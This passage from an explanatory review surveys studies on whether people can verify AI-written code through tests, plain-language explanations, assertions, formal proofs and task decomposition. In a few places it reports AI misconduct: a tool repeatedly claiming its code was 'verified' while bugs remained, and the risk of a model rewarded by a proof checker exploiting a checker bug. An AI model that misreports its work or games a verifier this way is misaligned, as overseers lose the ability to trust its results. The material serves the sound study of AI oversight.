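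Tools that write tests automatically are of limited help with this. Vir and colleagues note that these tools often derive the expected output from the existing code, so their tests treat what the program does as what the user wanted. In the shop example, such a test would confirm that the total stays the same.

Some qualities of a program also don't show in its output. Two programs can behave identically on every input even though one is easy to change and the other is so tangled that the next programmer will have to rewrite it. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish between programs that give the same results but differ in speed or readability. An overseer can at least detect a slow program by running it on large inputs, but difficulty of maintenance becomes apparent when somebody has to maintain the program, often long after the overseer has accepted it.

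### Building software by prompting alone

Some vibe coders never look at the code. They run the program and describe what is wrong with it. Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su (2026), in *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency*, studied what makes a person good at this. They gave 100 students in Zurich a tool that used Claude Sonnet 4 to write the code, which it hid, and showed them the finished application.

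In each of three tasks, the students explored a small working application, such as a meal planner, and had to get the AI system to rebuild it or add a feature. One of the researchers then graded each student's application feature by feature, without knowing whose it was. The students also wrote an essay of 300 to 450 words explaining a technical idea, and took a general reasoning test and a 12-question programming test on definitions, tracing code and completing code.

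Programming knowledge predicted success somewhat better than writing skill did. The application score had a correlation of 0.39 with the programming test and 0.29 with the essay (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). After the researchers allowed for general reasoning ability, the correlation with programming knowledge was 0.28, and the correlation with writing was 0.19 and no longer statistically significant. In a model with both skills, programming knowledge uniquely explained about twice as much of the variation in application scores as writing did. But the uncertainty ranges for the two estimates overlap a good deal, so the order could change in another sample.

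The programming students' advantage cannot have come from reading the code, since nobody saw it. Thorgeirsson and colleagues suggest that people who know how to program may be better at breaking a problem into parts or describing precisely what they want. They may also be better at testing, because they know where programs tend to go wrong. The study cannot separate these explanations or show that learning to program caused the better results. But students who did better on questions like those in the beginner studies were also better at directing work on a program whose code they could not see, which is one reason to doubt that being able to run a program makes knowledge of programming unnecessary.

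The average score was 0.45 out of 1, and the best student reached 0.83. These scores are low given that the students had a working example to compare their own application with, which few overseers have. The tool also told them which features of the example they had not yet tried, and in 297 of the 300 submissions the student had tried them all. Some of the shortfall came from the time limit, as several students ran out of time when they were close to finishing. The scores measure only the applications, so they cannot show how many students believed that a faulty application was complete.

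Every participant had also taken an introductory computer science course, so the study compares people who know more about programming with people who know less. It does not show how someone with no training would have done.

*Recursively Testing and Vibe Debugging a Google AI Studio Generated Vibe-Coded Database* (2026) describes a more hopeful case. A developer and a non-developer used prompts in Romanian to test and repair a moderately complex application that Google's AI tool had generated. The non-developer did about 80% of the work. In each round the tool reported that it had verified its code, but the team kept finding errors, some in the overall design. They eventually considered the application free of bugs.

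The case shows that a patient person without training can find and remove many faults that an AI system has declared absent. It doesn't show that none were left, since the team stopped when it found no more. A developer was also available throughout. The tool's repeated assurances are the more useful warning, because an overseer who believed "verified" would have stopped after the first round.

Most people test much less thoroughly. In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026), scientists described how they had checked AI-written code. Of roughly 500 accounts, 22.5% mentioned looking at the output, 19.4% reading the code and 16.2% looking at a plot. Only 7.5% mentioned comparing the output with an earlier result, and 2.8% mentioned a set of tests. One scientist was satisfied because the output "was similar to what I have been using". The oracle problem is severe for scientific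 code, because scientists often run it to learn something that nobody knows yet. A plausible plot may then be the only evidence they have, and it will be most convincing when it matches what they expected.

*From Prompting to Verification* surveyed 162 vibe coders, divided equally among non-developers, novices and professionals. In all three groups, the typical respondent agreed with the statement "I usually run the code once to see if it works." The groups differed in what else they did and in what happened when the program failed. About 45% of the professionals said they always checked AI-generated code before using it. The only respondents who said they never checked it were non-developers.

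When something went wrong, non-developers were more likely than professionals to ask the AI system again instead of looking for the fault themselves. They were also more likely than either of the other groups to give up because they could not understand the code. The typical non-developer agreed that they sometimes gave up for this reason, while the typical professional disagreed. Non-developers and professionals could both find out that a program was faulty by running it, but only the professionals could usually do something about it without relying on the system that had made the mistake.

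These differences may come more from practice than from whether someone is a professional developer. After the researchers controlled for how much people used AI tools and how many hours a week they programmed without them, the difference between the groups was no longer significant, and people who programmed more on their own checked more often. With 54 people in each group, the estimates are too uncertain to rule out a difference between professionals and non-developers with similar habits. The answers are also self-reported, and a "check" may be anything from a careful series of tests to a glance at the screen.

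## Can an overseer check an explanation or a specification instead of the code?

A non-programmer who cannot follow the faulty reverseWords function could still reject it if someone told her that it reverses every word again after sorting the list. She could recognize that she never asked for that step without knowing Python or coming up with a clever test input.

In many proposals for overseeing AI-written code, the overseer reads something shorter or plainer than the program, and a machine checks that the program matches it. Her verdict then depends on whether the text matches what she wants and whether the code matches the text. A machine can help with the second comparison, and how much it can help depends on the kind of text.

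| What the overseer reads | What ties it to the code |
|---|---|
| An explanation in plain language | Usually only the word of the AI system that wrote both |
| An assertion | The computer checks it each time the program runs |
| A formal specification with a proof | The computer checks in advance that it holds for every input |

### Explanations in plain language

In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) recruited ten people who worked in marketing, sales or business development and had no professional experience of programming or data science. An AI model answered each of eight business questions about a hypothetical TV company by writing and running code to analyze 27 weeks of marketing and sales data, then explained its methods and results. The participants saw only the explanations and had to list any shortcomings.

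Virk and Liu encouraged participants to be critical. They included a highlighted warning with each task that the AI system often made mistakes, and they paid the three best performers a $6 bonus on top of $8 in base pay. Participants had to restate the methods in their own words before criticizing them. The researchers also corrected the explanations where necessary so that each one described the code accurately in accessible language.

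The participants caught no flaw consistently, and all ten missed some flaws that could have led to a bad business decision. Spotting many of these flaws required no technical knowledge. One question was how much sales would rise if the company chose the best price between $800 and $1,200. The AI system had tried only $1,000, and five of the ten noticed. Another question was why sales peaked on certain dates. The answer ignored holidays, and most participants did not object to this, although people in marketing know that holidays matter. In general, participants were better at spotting a mistake in the explanation than at noticing something missing from it.

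Virk and Liu suspected that readers overlooked decisions buried in paragraphs, or could not think of alternatives to them. In a second study, 18 new participants read explanations divided into numbered steps, and half of the explanations also listed two alternatives for each step. On the pricing question, eight of the nine people who saw only the numbered steps noticed that the system had tried only one price, compared with four of the nine who also saw alternatives.

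These groups are very small. Even if the alternatives made no difference, a gap as wide as eight to four would arise by chance about one time in eight. The comparison with the first study's five out of ten is even less reliable, because the AI system had written new answers. Numbered steps made a substantial difference only for this flaw. On four of the eight questions, the people who saw alternatives found the most flaws, but these were not the flaws the alternatives pointed to. Virk and Liu think the alternatives may simply have made people think harder.

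Every answer contained at least one flaw, but participants did not have to accept or reject the answers, so the study gives no false acceptance rate. It does suggest that plain language removes only part of the difficulty, because participants had trouble applying what they knew about their own business to an unfamiliar method even when the explanation clarified the jargon.

Outside an experiment, nobody corrects the explanation before the overseer reads it. The AI system that wrote the code usually writes the explanation too, and may describe the program it was supposed to write instead of the one it wrote. An overseer who reads only the explanation cannot tell which of the two it describes.

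### Assertions

An assertion is a line of code that states a condition and stops the program with an error if the condition is false. The bill-splitting program could end with an assertion that the shares add up to the bill. The faulty version would stop the first time three people split $100, however complicated the rest of the code was. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) reports that AI-written assertions of this kind caught one in eight of the real bugs in a large collection from Java projects.

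The overseer still has to judge whether the assertion is correct. The programmers in Kaufman and Murali's experiment, two-thirds of whom were professional developers, did this poorly when the assertion was wrong. Each saw a series of short Python functions with descriptions and could assume that the functions worked. For each function, they decided whether an AI-written assertion about its output was correct, meaning that it would never fail on a correct output.

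These programmers accepted 74% of the right assertions (*a* in the earlier formula) and 51% of the wrong ones (*f*). If 20 of 100 assertions were wrong, they would accept 59 right ones and 10 wrong ones, so about 15% of the assertions they accepted would be wrong. The estimate for first-year students reading short C functions was also up to 15%. The tasks were too different for a close comparison, but most of these programmers were professionals and each assertion was only a line or two long, so a short text is not necessarily easy to judge.

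One of the functions, has_close_elements, takes a list of numbers and a threshold. It should answer "yes" if any two of the numbers are closer together than the threshold. An AI system produced an assertion that means "if the answer is yes, the list contains two numbers with different values that are closer together than the threshold." Suppose the list is 1, 5, 5 and the threshold is 0.5.

| Numbers compared | Distance | Closer than 0.5? | Does the assertion count this pair? |
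|---|---|---|---|
| First and second (1 and 5) | 4 | No | Yes |
| First and third (1 and 5) | 4 | No | Yes |
| Second and third (5 and 5) | 0 | Yes | No, because the values are equal |

The right answer is "yes", because the two 5s are zero apart. But the assertion skips that pair, finds no other pair that is close enough, and stops a correct program. Requiring two different values was presumably meant to keep the computer from comparing a number with itself, but the assertion should have required two different positions in the list instead.

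The assertion also has a second fault. It checks nothing when the answer is "no", so a function that always answered "no" would pass.

The first fault makes the assertion too strict, and the second makes it too weak. A weak assertion lets wrong programs through. A strict one causes false alarms, and it can do more damage if an AI system has to make the program satisfy it. The system could break a correct program by changing has_close_elements to answer "no" for 1, 5, 5.

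Of the programmers who saw an incorrect assertion for this function, 17.6% recognized that it was wrong, while 76.9% of those who saw a correct one recognized that it was right. The gap was wider for a function that lists the numbers two lists have in common without repeats, where 10% recognized that the incorrect assertion was wrong and 92% recognized that the correct one was right. Given the lists 1, 1, 2 and 1, 4, this second function should return a single 1, but the incorrect assertion required two.

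Kaufman and Murali asked ten more people to think aloud while judging assertions. Participants often compared an assertion with the function's description clause by clause, and the assertions that allowed this tended to be easier. One participant saw immediately that an assertion was "missing the requirement that they are all integers". This comparison probably works less well when every clause has a counterpart in the description but one is slightly wrong, as in has_close_elements.

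In the main experiment, people who caught an incorrect assertion took 123 seconds on average, compared with 97 for people who accepted one. More experienced programmers did no better than the others.

Some assertions came with a comment explaining them in plain English. The comments brought no overall benefit, even when they were accurate, although Kaufman and Murali had predicted that they would help. When a comment left out one of the assertion's conditions, readers judged less accurately than with an accurate comment, and were more confident than readers who had no comment (4.25 against 3.99 on a five-point scale). An overseer who asks an AI system to explain an assertion may therefore become more confident in her verdict without being right more often.

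GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the assertions. Newer models would presumably make fewer mistakes, so an overseer would see fewer wrong assertions, but there is no reason to think the remaining ones would be easier to spot.

### What a proof guarantees

An assertion catches a fault only when somebody runs the program on an input that triggers it. A proof can rule the fault out beforehand. To prove anything about a program, one first needs a formal specification. Let *T* be a restaurant bill in cents, *n* the number of diners, and *s*₁ to *s*ₙ their shares. A specification for splitting the bill equally might have two conditions:

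1. *s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₙ = *T*
2. No two shares differ by more than one cent.

Suppose an AI system writes a program to split a bill of *T* cents among *n* diners. The program divides *T* by *n* to get a quotient *q* and a remainder *r*. It charges everyone *q* cents, and charges each of the first *r* diners one cent more. The shares add up to *nq* + *r*, which equals *T* by the definition of a remainder. Every share is either *q* or *q* + 1, so no two differ by more than a cent. When three people split $100, *q* is 3,333 and *r* is 1, so one person pays $33.34 and the other two pay $33.33 each.

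This short argument covers every possible bill and every party of at least one diner, which no number of tests could do. Proofs about larger programs can run to many thousands of lines, but the overseer doesn't have to read them, because a separate program called a proof checker confirms each step. It also doesn't matter who wrote the proof. If the checker works correctly, it will reject a program that violates the specification, even though the AI system may be far more capable than its overseer or trained in a way that favors faults she would miss.

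For decades, proving that a program meets its specification was impractical for most projects, because the proofs took much more work to write than the programs. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) tested nine AI models on thousands of formal specifications, each of which required a program and a proof that the program met the specification. At least one of the nine models succeeded on each of 82% of the tasks in a language called Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Most of the tasks needed fewer than 100 lines of code.

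Those rates are already out of date. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, published by the security company Trail of Bits in September 2026, discusses Anthropic's complete proof of the theorem, which runs to 13 million lines of Lean. It also presents a far shorter "proof" that Lean accepted only because of a bug. Lean's developers have since fixed the bug, which affected every stable version up to 4.33.1.

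*When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), an essay by one of Lean's developers, argues that a model can learn to pass any fixed set of tests. Its claim that nobody can game a proof is too strong, because a model rewarded for the checker's approval could learn to exploit a bug like the one above. Bursuc and colleagues had to guard against simpler tricks, such as a placeholder that tells Lean to skip a step. The essay sensibly recommends keeping the core of the checker down to a few thousand lines and having independent versions check the same proofs.

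### What a proof leaves out

The same essay describes how an AI agent rewrote zlib, a widely used program for compressing data, and proved that compressing any data under a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. This guarantee is strong, but a program that "compressed" data by copying it unchanged would also satisfy it. The guarantee also does not ensure that the new program can open files compressed by the old one. The developers relied on zlib's existing tests for evidence that the two programs behaved alike.

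*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a search for faults in a verified version of zlib. An AI agent ran the program 105 million times on unusual or damaged inputs and found no memory faults in the verified code, but it found two bugs elsewhere. The first was in the part that opens archives, which had no proofs and crashed on a 156-byte file labeled as containing several exabytes (billions of gigabytes). The second was in the underlying software that every Lean program needs to run, which the proofs assumed worked.

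In both cases, the proof did not cover the part that failed. A specification can also be too weak on the behavior it does cover. If the overseer of the bill program approved only the first condition, that the shares must add up to the bill, an AI system could satisfy it by charging one diner for everything.

Experts make this kind of mistake too. Lahiri describes an AI-written specification for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists and allowed no repeats. Expert reviewers had labeled it "strong", but an empty list always satisfies it. The specification should also have required every shared element to appear in the result.

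A computer found this mistake by testing the specification. For the lists 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4, the right result is 2, 3. A good specification accepts that result and rejects altered versions of it, such as an empty list. An overseer can arrange such a test before any program exists and without reading the specification, but she has to supply or recognize the right results, as she would when testing a program.

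Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of the tasks the models had solved and judged about 9% of the specifications too weak. Another 15% were poor translations from another language. When a specification was weak, the models sometimes satisfied it with a trivial program, which was correct for the task as written.

### Who writes the specification?

If AI systems can write programs and proofs, they can also write the specifications. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works on 500 problems from real software projects. They had an AI agent, Claude Opus 4.8, fix each problem and then ran hidden tests on the result. The ranges in the table cover three verification tools.

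| What the agent had besides the problem report | Repairs that passed the hidden tests |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.0% |
| A verification tool, and instructions to write its own specification | 83.8–85.6% |
| The location of the code to repair | 88.2% |
| A verification tool and a correct formal specification | 94.0–96.2% |

Giving the agent a correct specification helped a great deal, even beyond showing it where to look, but having it write its own specification did not help at all. This makes sense, because an agent that misunderstands a problem is likely to write the misunderstanding into the specification and then prove that its repair conforms to it.

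When Ma and colleagues had the agent write specifications alone, an audit passed 56% of them. The most common failing was describing some of the necessary changes correctly but leaving out others. The auditors were AI systems, so the 56% figure is an estimate.

Overseers do not have the correct specifications used in this experiment, which Ma and colleagues produced with a process that had access to the known repair for each problem. The experiment therefore shows how much a good specification helps an AI system, but not where an overseer would get one.

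It also shows what formal language adds. When the agent received an equivalent specification in structured English, 97.8% of its repairs passed the hidden tests. But when AI auditors searched for inputs on which each repair behaved differently from the known repair, only 80.0% of the repairs passed this check. Some of the differences may have been harmless, since two good repairs can treat an unusual input differently. With formal specifications, also requiring a proof lowered the success rate by less than one percentage point on average.

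An AI system may also write a specification after the code exists. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) examined specifications that AI models wrote for faulty programs. Many correctly failed to match the program, but only about a quarter of the faulty programs received a specification that was both well formed and consistent with the requirements. In over half of the specifications that wrongly matched a faulty program (82% for GPT-5.5), the code had misled the model, and the rest were too weak. An overseer should therefore ask for the specification before the code is written, or from a system that has not seen the code.

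None of these precautions can establish what the overseer meant. Lahiri gives the example of a request to "remove duplicates" from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. The person asking might want 1, 2, 3, 4, or might want 1, 3, 4, with both 2s removed. An AI system could write a flawless specification, program and proof for either reading. Only the person who made the request knows which one she meant, and she could easily indicate it by choosing between the two results.

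### Can people tell whether a formal specification is right?

Researchers often describe formal specifications as easy for people to interpret. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, looked at 25 papers that made this claim about specifications for autonomous systems, and found that no paper had tested it on anyone but its own authors. So they tested it with 62 people, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods.

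The specifications used signal temporal logic, a notation for what must be true at every moment, or at some moment, within a period of time. They governed the blue team in a simple game of capture the flag on a grid. Participants saw a starting position and a specification, and chose whether every plan that satisfied the specification would win the game, some such plan would lose, or no plan could satisfy it. A specification was valid in the first case and invalid in the other two. An overseer faces a similar question, because she also has to consider everything that a specification allows.

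Participants judged the specifications correctly 45% of the time. Half of the specifications were valid, so someone who always answered "valid" would have averaged 50%. Participants leaned towards "valid", and when a specification allowed the blue team to lose, they were wrong more often than right. People familiar with formal methods did somewhat better, but they were as confident when wrong as when right. Translating the notation into English or presenting it as a decision tree made no significant difference, although participants preferred the English.

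Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in a follow-up also titled *STL*, tried to improve these results by making people work through examples. Some of their 55 participants had to draw paths for the blue player before answering. They needed three paths that satisfied the specification and won to call it valid, or one that satisfied it and lost to call it invalid. In one group, the computer also checked whether each path satisfied the specification.

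| Group | Right verdicts |
|---|---|
| No examples required | 62% |
| Examples without feedback | 66% |
| Examples with feedback | 67% |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time, since there were only two possible answers. The differences between the groups were not significant, though drawing the examples roughly doubled the time people took. Three winning paths show very little about whether a losing one exists. One participant took a better approach, imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and checking whether it could get caught without breaking the specification. If it could not, the specification ruled out that danger. Hurley and colleagues suggest that computers could look for cases where the robot gets caught while following the specification, and show them to people.

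These experiments probably understate what a trained overseer could do, because most participants were new to the notation and had only a short introduction to it. But their goal was to win a small game with fixed rules, and a real overseer's goals are seldom that clear.

### What the overseer gains

With a proof that the code meets its specification, the overseer no longer has to search for places where it doesn't. If the bill program made a mistake on even one date in the year, the two conditions could not be proved for all dates. This is true however long the program is and however difficult its author's ideas are, which are the two gaps between reader and author that teaching cannot close.

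A specification may also use terms the accountant understands better than code. She could help write one for her reconciliation script, because she knows the rules the script must enforce. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* suggests another kind of readable specification, a slow program that is obviously correct. For the restaurant bill, such a program could charge each person at the table one cent in turn until it had covered the total. Anyone can see that this is fair. An AI system could then write a faster program and prove that it always gives the same shares.

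For some software, a specification of this kind is hard to write or would leave out what matters. Ma and colleagues could not produce one for 22 of the 266 tasks in a second collection, mostly because the changes only renamed or moved code. People also want a website to be pleasant to use, which no one knows how to express as a formula.

An overseer still has to catch mistakes in the specification, especially omissions. Someone who does not know that attackers can break MD5 will not think to forbid it, and a program that uses it can come with a valid proof that it meets her specification. The essay gives a subtler example, in which the time a program takes to encrypt a message reveals something about the secret key. A proof can rule this out only if the specification covers timing.

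Running a verified program is therefore still worthwhile. If the accountant runs it on last month's accounts and gets a result she doesn't want, she has found something missing from the specification that she could not have learned from a proof. She should correct the specification before the AI system writes the next version, because any program the system proves against the old specification may repeat the mistake.

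## Does splitting the work into small decisions help?

An accountant may be unable to say whether the whole specification for her reconciliation script is right, but she can probably say whether a refund belongs to the month of the sale or the month of the repayment. Decomposition uses this by splitting a judgment that is too hard for the overseer into smaller ones she can make. An AI system usually does the splitting, and a rule combines her answers into a verdict. The usual rule is to accept the whole only if she accepts every part.

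Splitting the work does not help by itself. Suppose 20 of every 100 programs are incorrect, and an overseer accepts 90% of the correct programs and 50% of the incorrect ones. The table shows what happens if she instead judges each program in five parts, assuming an incorrect program has one incorrect part.

| How she judges | Right parts accepted | Wrong parts accepted | Right programs accepted (*a*) | Wrong programs accepted (*f*) | Wrong share of what she accepts |
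|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole program | – | – | 90% | 50% | 12% |
| Five parts, no easier to judge than the whole | 90% | 50% | 59% | 33% | 12% |
| Five parts, each easier to judge | 98% | 20% | 90% | 18% | 5% |

In the second row she accepts fewer wrong programs, but only because she accepts fewer programs overall. Splitting helps only if the parts are easier to judge than the whole. The table's figures also hold only if her mistakes on different parts are unrelated and every fault is inside one of the parts.

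### Repairing a program in labeled pieces

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming*, tested whether splitting the work helps people repair code. (Wen and Zhong also worked on the study of students misled by a model trained for approval.) They chose 30 contest problems for which GPT-4, a leading model at the time, had written a faulty program. Thirty Python programmers spent 177 hours in total repairing the programs. Eleven were experts, including six medalists from national or international programming olympiads. The 19 non-experts could solve medium-level problems on the practice site LeetCode, but rarely hard ones.

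The programmers worked either on GPT-4's original program or on a version that a model had split into named functions, each with a description of what it does. The split version had to give the same outputs as the original on the tests, so splitting did not remove the faults. The table shows how many programs passed every test after repair.

| | Original program | Split program |
|---|---|---|
| Non-experts | 30.0% | 63.3% |
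| Experts | 56.7% | 90.0% |

With the split programs, non-experts did slightly better than experts did without them. Their programs also reached an average of 68% of tests passed in 12 minutes instead of 40. Nearly all of the benefit came on hard problems.

The labels often helped people see what was wrong before they read the details. In a problem about doors, one function switched all the doors by calling another that switched a single door. This showed that the program treated each door separately, although the problem linked them. In another program, two functions each checked for a special case, and people quickly noticed that a third case was missing.

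To find out which splits help, Wen and colleagues defined a measure called assistive value:

*V* = ∫₀ᵀ *q*(*t*) d*t*

Here *q*(*t*) is the share of tests the program passes after someone has worked on it for *t* minutes, and *T* is the time available. Suppose a program passes 40% of its tests at first and a person has 30 minutes to work on it. If she fixes it completely after 20 minutes, the value is 0.4 × 20 + 1 × 10 = 18. If a better split lets her fix it after 5 minutes, the value is 0.4 × 5 + 1 × 25 = 27. The value is higher when the final program passes more tests and when the repair is quicker.

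Programmers could not predict which split would help more. When Wen and colleagues asked them to choose between two, the majority of three was right 49.5% of the time, no better than chance. GPT-4 was right 78.1% of the time after seeing a few examples of how earlier repairs had gone. Simplicity did not predict helpfulness well either. A mechanical rule that put every loop and every "if" into its own function produced the simplest pieces, but they did not help people much. An overseer who picks the split that looks clearest may therefore not pick the one that helps her most.

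The experiment is better evidence about whether people can repair programs than about whether they can judge them. The programmers knew that the programs were faulty, and the interface showed how many hidden tests each one passed, so, like the Auckland students with their failed tests, they only had to find out what was wrong. The programmers were also far more skilled than students finishing a first course, few of whom could solve a medium-level contest problem. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they tested neither novices nor the subtle errors that people tend to overlook.

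They did collect verdicts from AI judges. GPT-3.5, a weaker model, judged 6.1% of GPT-4's programs correctly when they were whole and 22.4% when they were split. Splitting raised the score a lot, but more than 80% of the programs were wrong, so a judge that rejected everything would have scored over 80%. Even when the programs were split, GPT-3.5 must have accepted at least 70% of the wrong ones.

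### Do people find more faults in smaller pieces?

di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues (2019), in *The effects of change decomposition on code review*, asked 28 professional developers and graduate students to review a change to a small arcade game. The change was about 100 lines long and did two unrelated things: it gave an enemy new behavior and reorganized some existing code. It contained three planted defects. Half of the reviewers saw it as a single change, and the other half saw it as two.

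Each group of 14 could have found 42 defects in total. Reviewers of the single change found 20, and reviewers of the split change found 17, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The split-change group raised fewer false alarms (one versus six) but understood the purpose of the change no better. Only one of the 28 reviewers found the third defect. Splitting might help more with a longer change, since 100 lines is already manageable to read.

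*Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (2024) comes closer to measuring false acceptance. Its 18 participants, all proficient in Python, used an AI system to answer questions about data. The researchers chose tasks that the system always got wrong without help. One task was to find the top-rated products by Nivea, and the system missed products listed under the company's sub-brands. Participants knew they were responsible for finding such mistakes, and they told the experimenter when they thought the answer was right.

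Each participant did two tasks with a system that presented the whole solution at once, two with a system that divided the work into three phases, and two with one that went step by step. They declared success with a fault remaining in 13 of 36 tasks with the whole solution, 10 of 36 with phases and 8 of 36 with steps, but these differences were not statistically significant. Participants clearly felt more in control with both divided versions, and found checking easier. One participant felt less need to validate the result because they had inspected each step, which is reasonable only if the steps cover everything that can go wrong.

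### Turning a vague wish into requirements

An overseer can also split up decisions before any code exists. Zhou and colleagues, whose account of sandwiching appeared earlier, built a system that does this for people who want a website but cannot specify it. The user starts with a request such as "I want to build a recipe-sharing platform." The system then works as follows:

1. It draws up a tree of topics under five headings, including core functions, business rules and the design of the user's experience.
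2. It takes one topic at a time and asks the user to choose between options or rank them. She can also answer "don't care" or "don't know".
3. It summarizes her answers and revises the remaining topics to fit them.
4. When no topics remain, it writes a requirements document for a coding agent to follow.

In one session, a person wanted a tool to warn them when a website became slow. The system asked whether the alerts should be quiet, balanced or sensitive, and how to define "slow". Both questions had an option marked "recommended", and the person chose it both times. This saves effort, but someone who takes the recommended option is approving the AI system's decision, much as the programmers in Fakhoury and colleagues' study agreed to proposed outputs.

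To score the method, Zhou and colleagues had an AI model write a detailed requirements document for each of 37 real websites. These documents stood for what the user wanted. An AI judge then judged what share of those requirements each new document satisfied, and that share is the score. The slow-website document, for example, lost points because it included no way for other programs to use the tool.

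| Model | Coding agent, no questions | Free dialogue | Question tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.481 | 0.503 | 0.670 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.597 | 0.565 | 0.618 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.554 |

The paper's headline improvement of 54% comes from the last row and compares the tree with free dialogue (0.554 / 0.359 = 1.54). The improvement is 19% over Google's coding agent, which received only the opening request. For Claude it is less than 4%. The 54% figure also depends on how the scores for the document's five sections are combined. A plain average of the published section scores gives Gemini 0.403 for free dialogue and 0.528 for the tree, an improvement of 31%.

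Most of the users were simulated by an AI model that had the full list of wishes and answered the questions in the role of a non-expert. Its answers matched those of human annotators 68% of the time, while the annotators agreed with one another 72% of the time, so it was a fair stand-in by that standard. But real users often don't have a complete list of wishes. The only human test of the questions involved one non-expert and ten cases. The score rose as this person answered more questions, which suggests that the answers were useful, but it doesn't show that the tree works better than an ordinary conversation with the same person.

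Zhou and colleagues also had a coding agent build websites from the documents. The sites scored 0.656 when the documents came from the question tree and 0.338 when the documents were written without asking the user anything. Human judges also favored the sites from the question tree, though they scored only the sites that could be put online.

All these scores measure how well the result fits the user's wishes, not whether the code is free of bugs. Even if a document states that the shares of a restaurant bill must add up, the program may still lose a cent. Zhou and colleagues' method helps with what they call the specification gap, and they leave the supervision of code to future work. They also warn that the system could amplify an early misunderstanding, because each answer shapes the questions that follow.

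### Judges who see only one step

The programmers who repaired split programs could look at every piece. Nobody can do that when the job is big enough, so in a stricter form of decomposition, called factored evaluation, each judge sees one step without the others. The research organization Ought (2020) tested this approach on arguments about film reviews.

An expert read a review by the critic Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then argued for the claim with smaller claims, each supported by quotations. A second expert added quotations against it. Judges who had not read the review saw a single step and estimated how likely it was to hold, for example how likely a smaller claim was to be true given the quotations. At least four people judged each step, and the method accepted a claim only if every step passed.

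The results depended heavily on how the researchers combined the judges' estimates. A cautious setting relied on roughly the most skeptical judge of each step. A more moderate setting used the estimate a quarter of the way up from the lowest and required it to exceed 50%.

| Setting | True claims accepted (of 24) | False claims accepted (of 25) |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 10 | 1 |
| Moderate | 12 | 9 |

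The cautious setting appears to accept few false claims, but the researchers chose it after seeing the results, and it rejected more than half of the true claims. Across the settings they reported for these arguments, between 55% and 69% of verdicts were right, compared with 51% if every claim had been rejected. Ought calls the method brittle in this form because judges disagreed widely about the same step. The judges also leaned towards "true", even for false claims.

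In eight of the nine false acceptances under the moderate setting, judges had overlooked missing evidence. For example, one claim was that a reviewer was glad that a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. It was split into smaller claims, including that the film made political statements and that the reviewer was excited about its spread. Nothing showed that the reviewer was excited because of the political statement; the reviewer cared about the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert could not point out the missing evidence because the rules allowed only quotations.

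Another claim described a film's characters as high-school activists, which seemed to fit the words "kids" and "brats" in the quotations. Remarks scattered through the review showed that the characters were young adults, but no short quotation made this clear. The judges could not have found the missing context by reading their own step more carefully.

This experiment was small and exploratory. Splitting the work should help more with code than with film criticism, because a function's behavior is more definite than a critic's tone and a computer can test it. But someone still has to judge whether the parts, if they all do what their labels say, together do what the overseer wanted, and the argument about the banned film failed at that step.

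### Faults between the parts

Suppose one part of the bill-splitting program calculates each share in cents and another prints it as dollars. Each part does what its label says, but a diner who owes $33.33 gets a bill for $3,333. Someone who approves each part separately will miss the error. Even the professionals in Basili and Selby's study, who could see the whole program, missed most faults of this kind.

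*Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) similarly notes that a reviewer can often comment on names and readability from the changed lines alone, but has to understand the whole change to find a fault in what the program does. The paper also reports that unrelated tasks in the same change make defects harder to notice. A good split therefore puts unrelated tasks in separate changes and keeps together the lines that depend on each other.

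AI systems can make such cuts in fairly large changes. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents*, built a tool that divides an agent's change into a series of smaller ones and checks that the program still runs after each. This is difficult because edits can depend on each other. For example, if one edit replaces the only entry in a list of storage systems and another makes the new entry the default, the program crashes when either is applied without the other. Four other methods left the program unable to run at some point in 21% to 37% of the series they produced.

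Jiang and colleagues then collected 453 changes, typically touching seven files each, that had broken something in real Python projects. They asked AI agents to fix what had broken, with and without the series of smaller changes. Because the program ran after every step, a computer could also rerun the failed tests along the series and identify the step that had probably caused the failure. With this help, one model's success rate rose from 26.9% to 31.3% and another's from 30.8% to 36.0%. In a smaller test of four more models, two improved and two did not.

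The gains are modest, and some of them may come from the computer's search rather than from having smaller pieces to read. Five of the six models also broke other parts of the program more often. One fixed the original failures in 79.3% of cases, up from 70.7%, but caused new ones in 43.3%, up from 34.0%, so its overall success rate fell slightly. Misleading labels also caused problems. In one attempt, an agent kept doubting a correct repair because it conflicted with the description of an earlier change.

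Another remedy is to show people how a program's parts fit together. In *Vibe-GUIDE*, Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues (2026) gave eight developers a map of the parts that updated as an AI agent changed the code, and gave eight others only a chat window. Both groups used the agent to make three changes to a real text-formatting library, and everyone passed the tests. On questions about the features they had just added, the typical developer scored 6.0 out of 16 with the map and 5.5 without it. Those with the map earned more of their points on how the parts were related and fewer on where the code was. With such small groups, this difference may be due to chance. All eight map users admitted accepting some changes without really checking them.

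Many developers ask only for small changes, so they don't have to split up large ones. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) quotes experienced programmers who give agents only tasks small enough to review, partly because a small change is easier to undo. These habits are sensible, but neither the programmers' accounts nor the experiments on large programs measure how often people accept faulty changes that they see in pieces.

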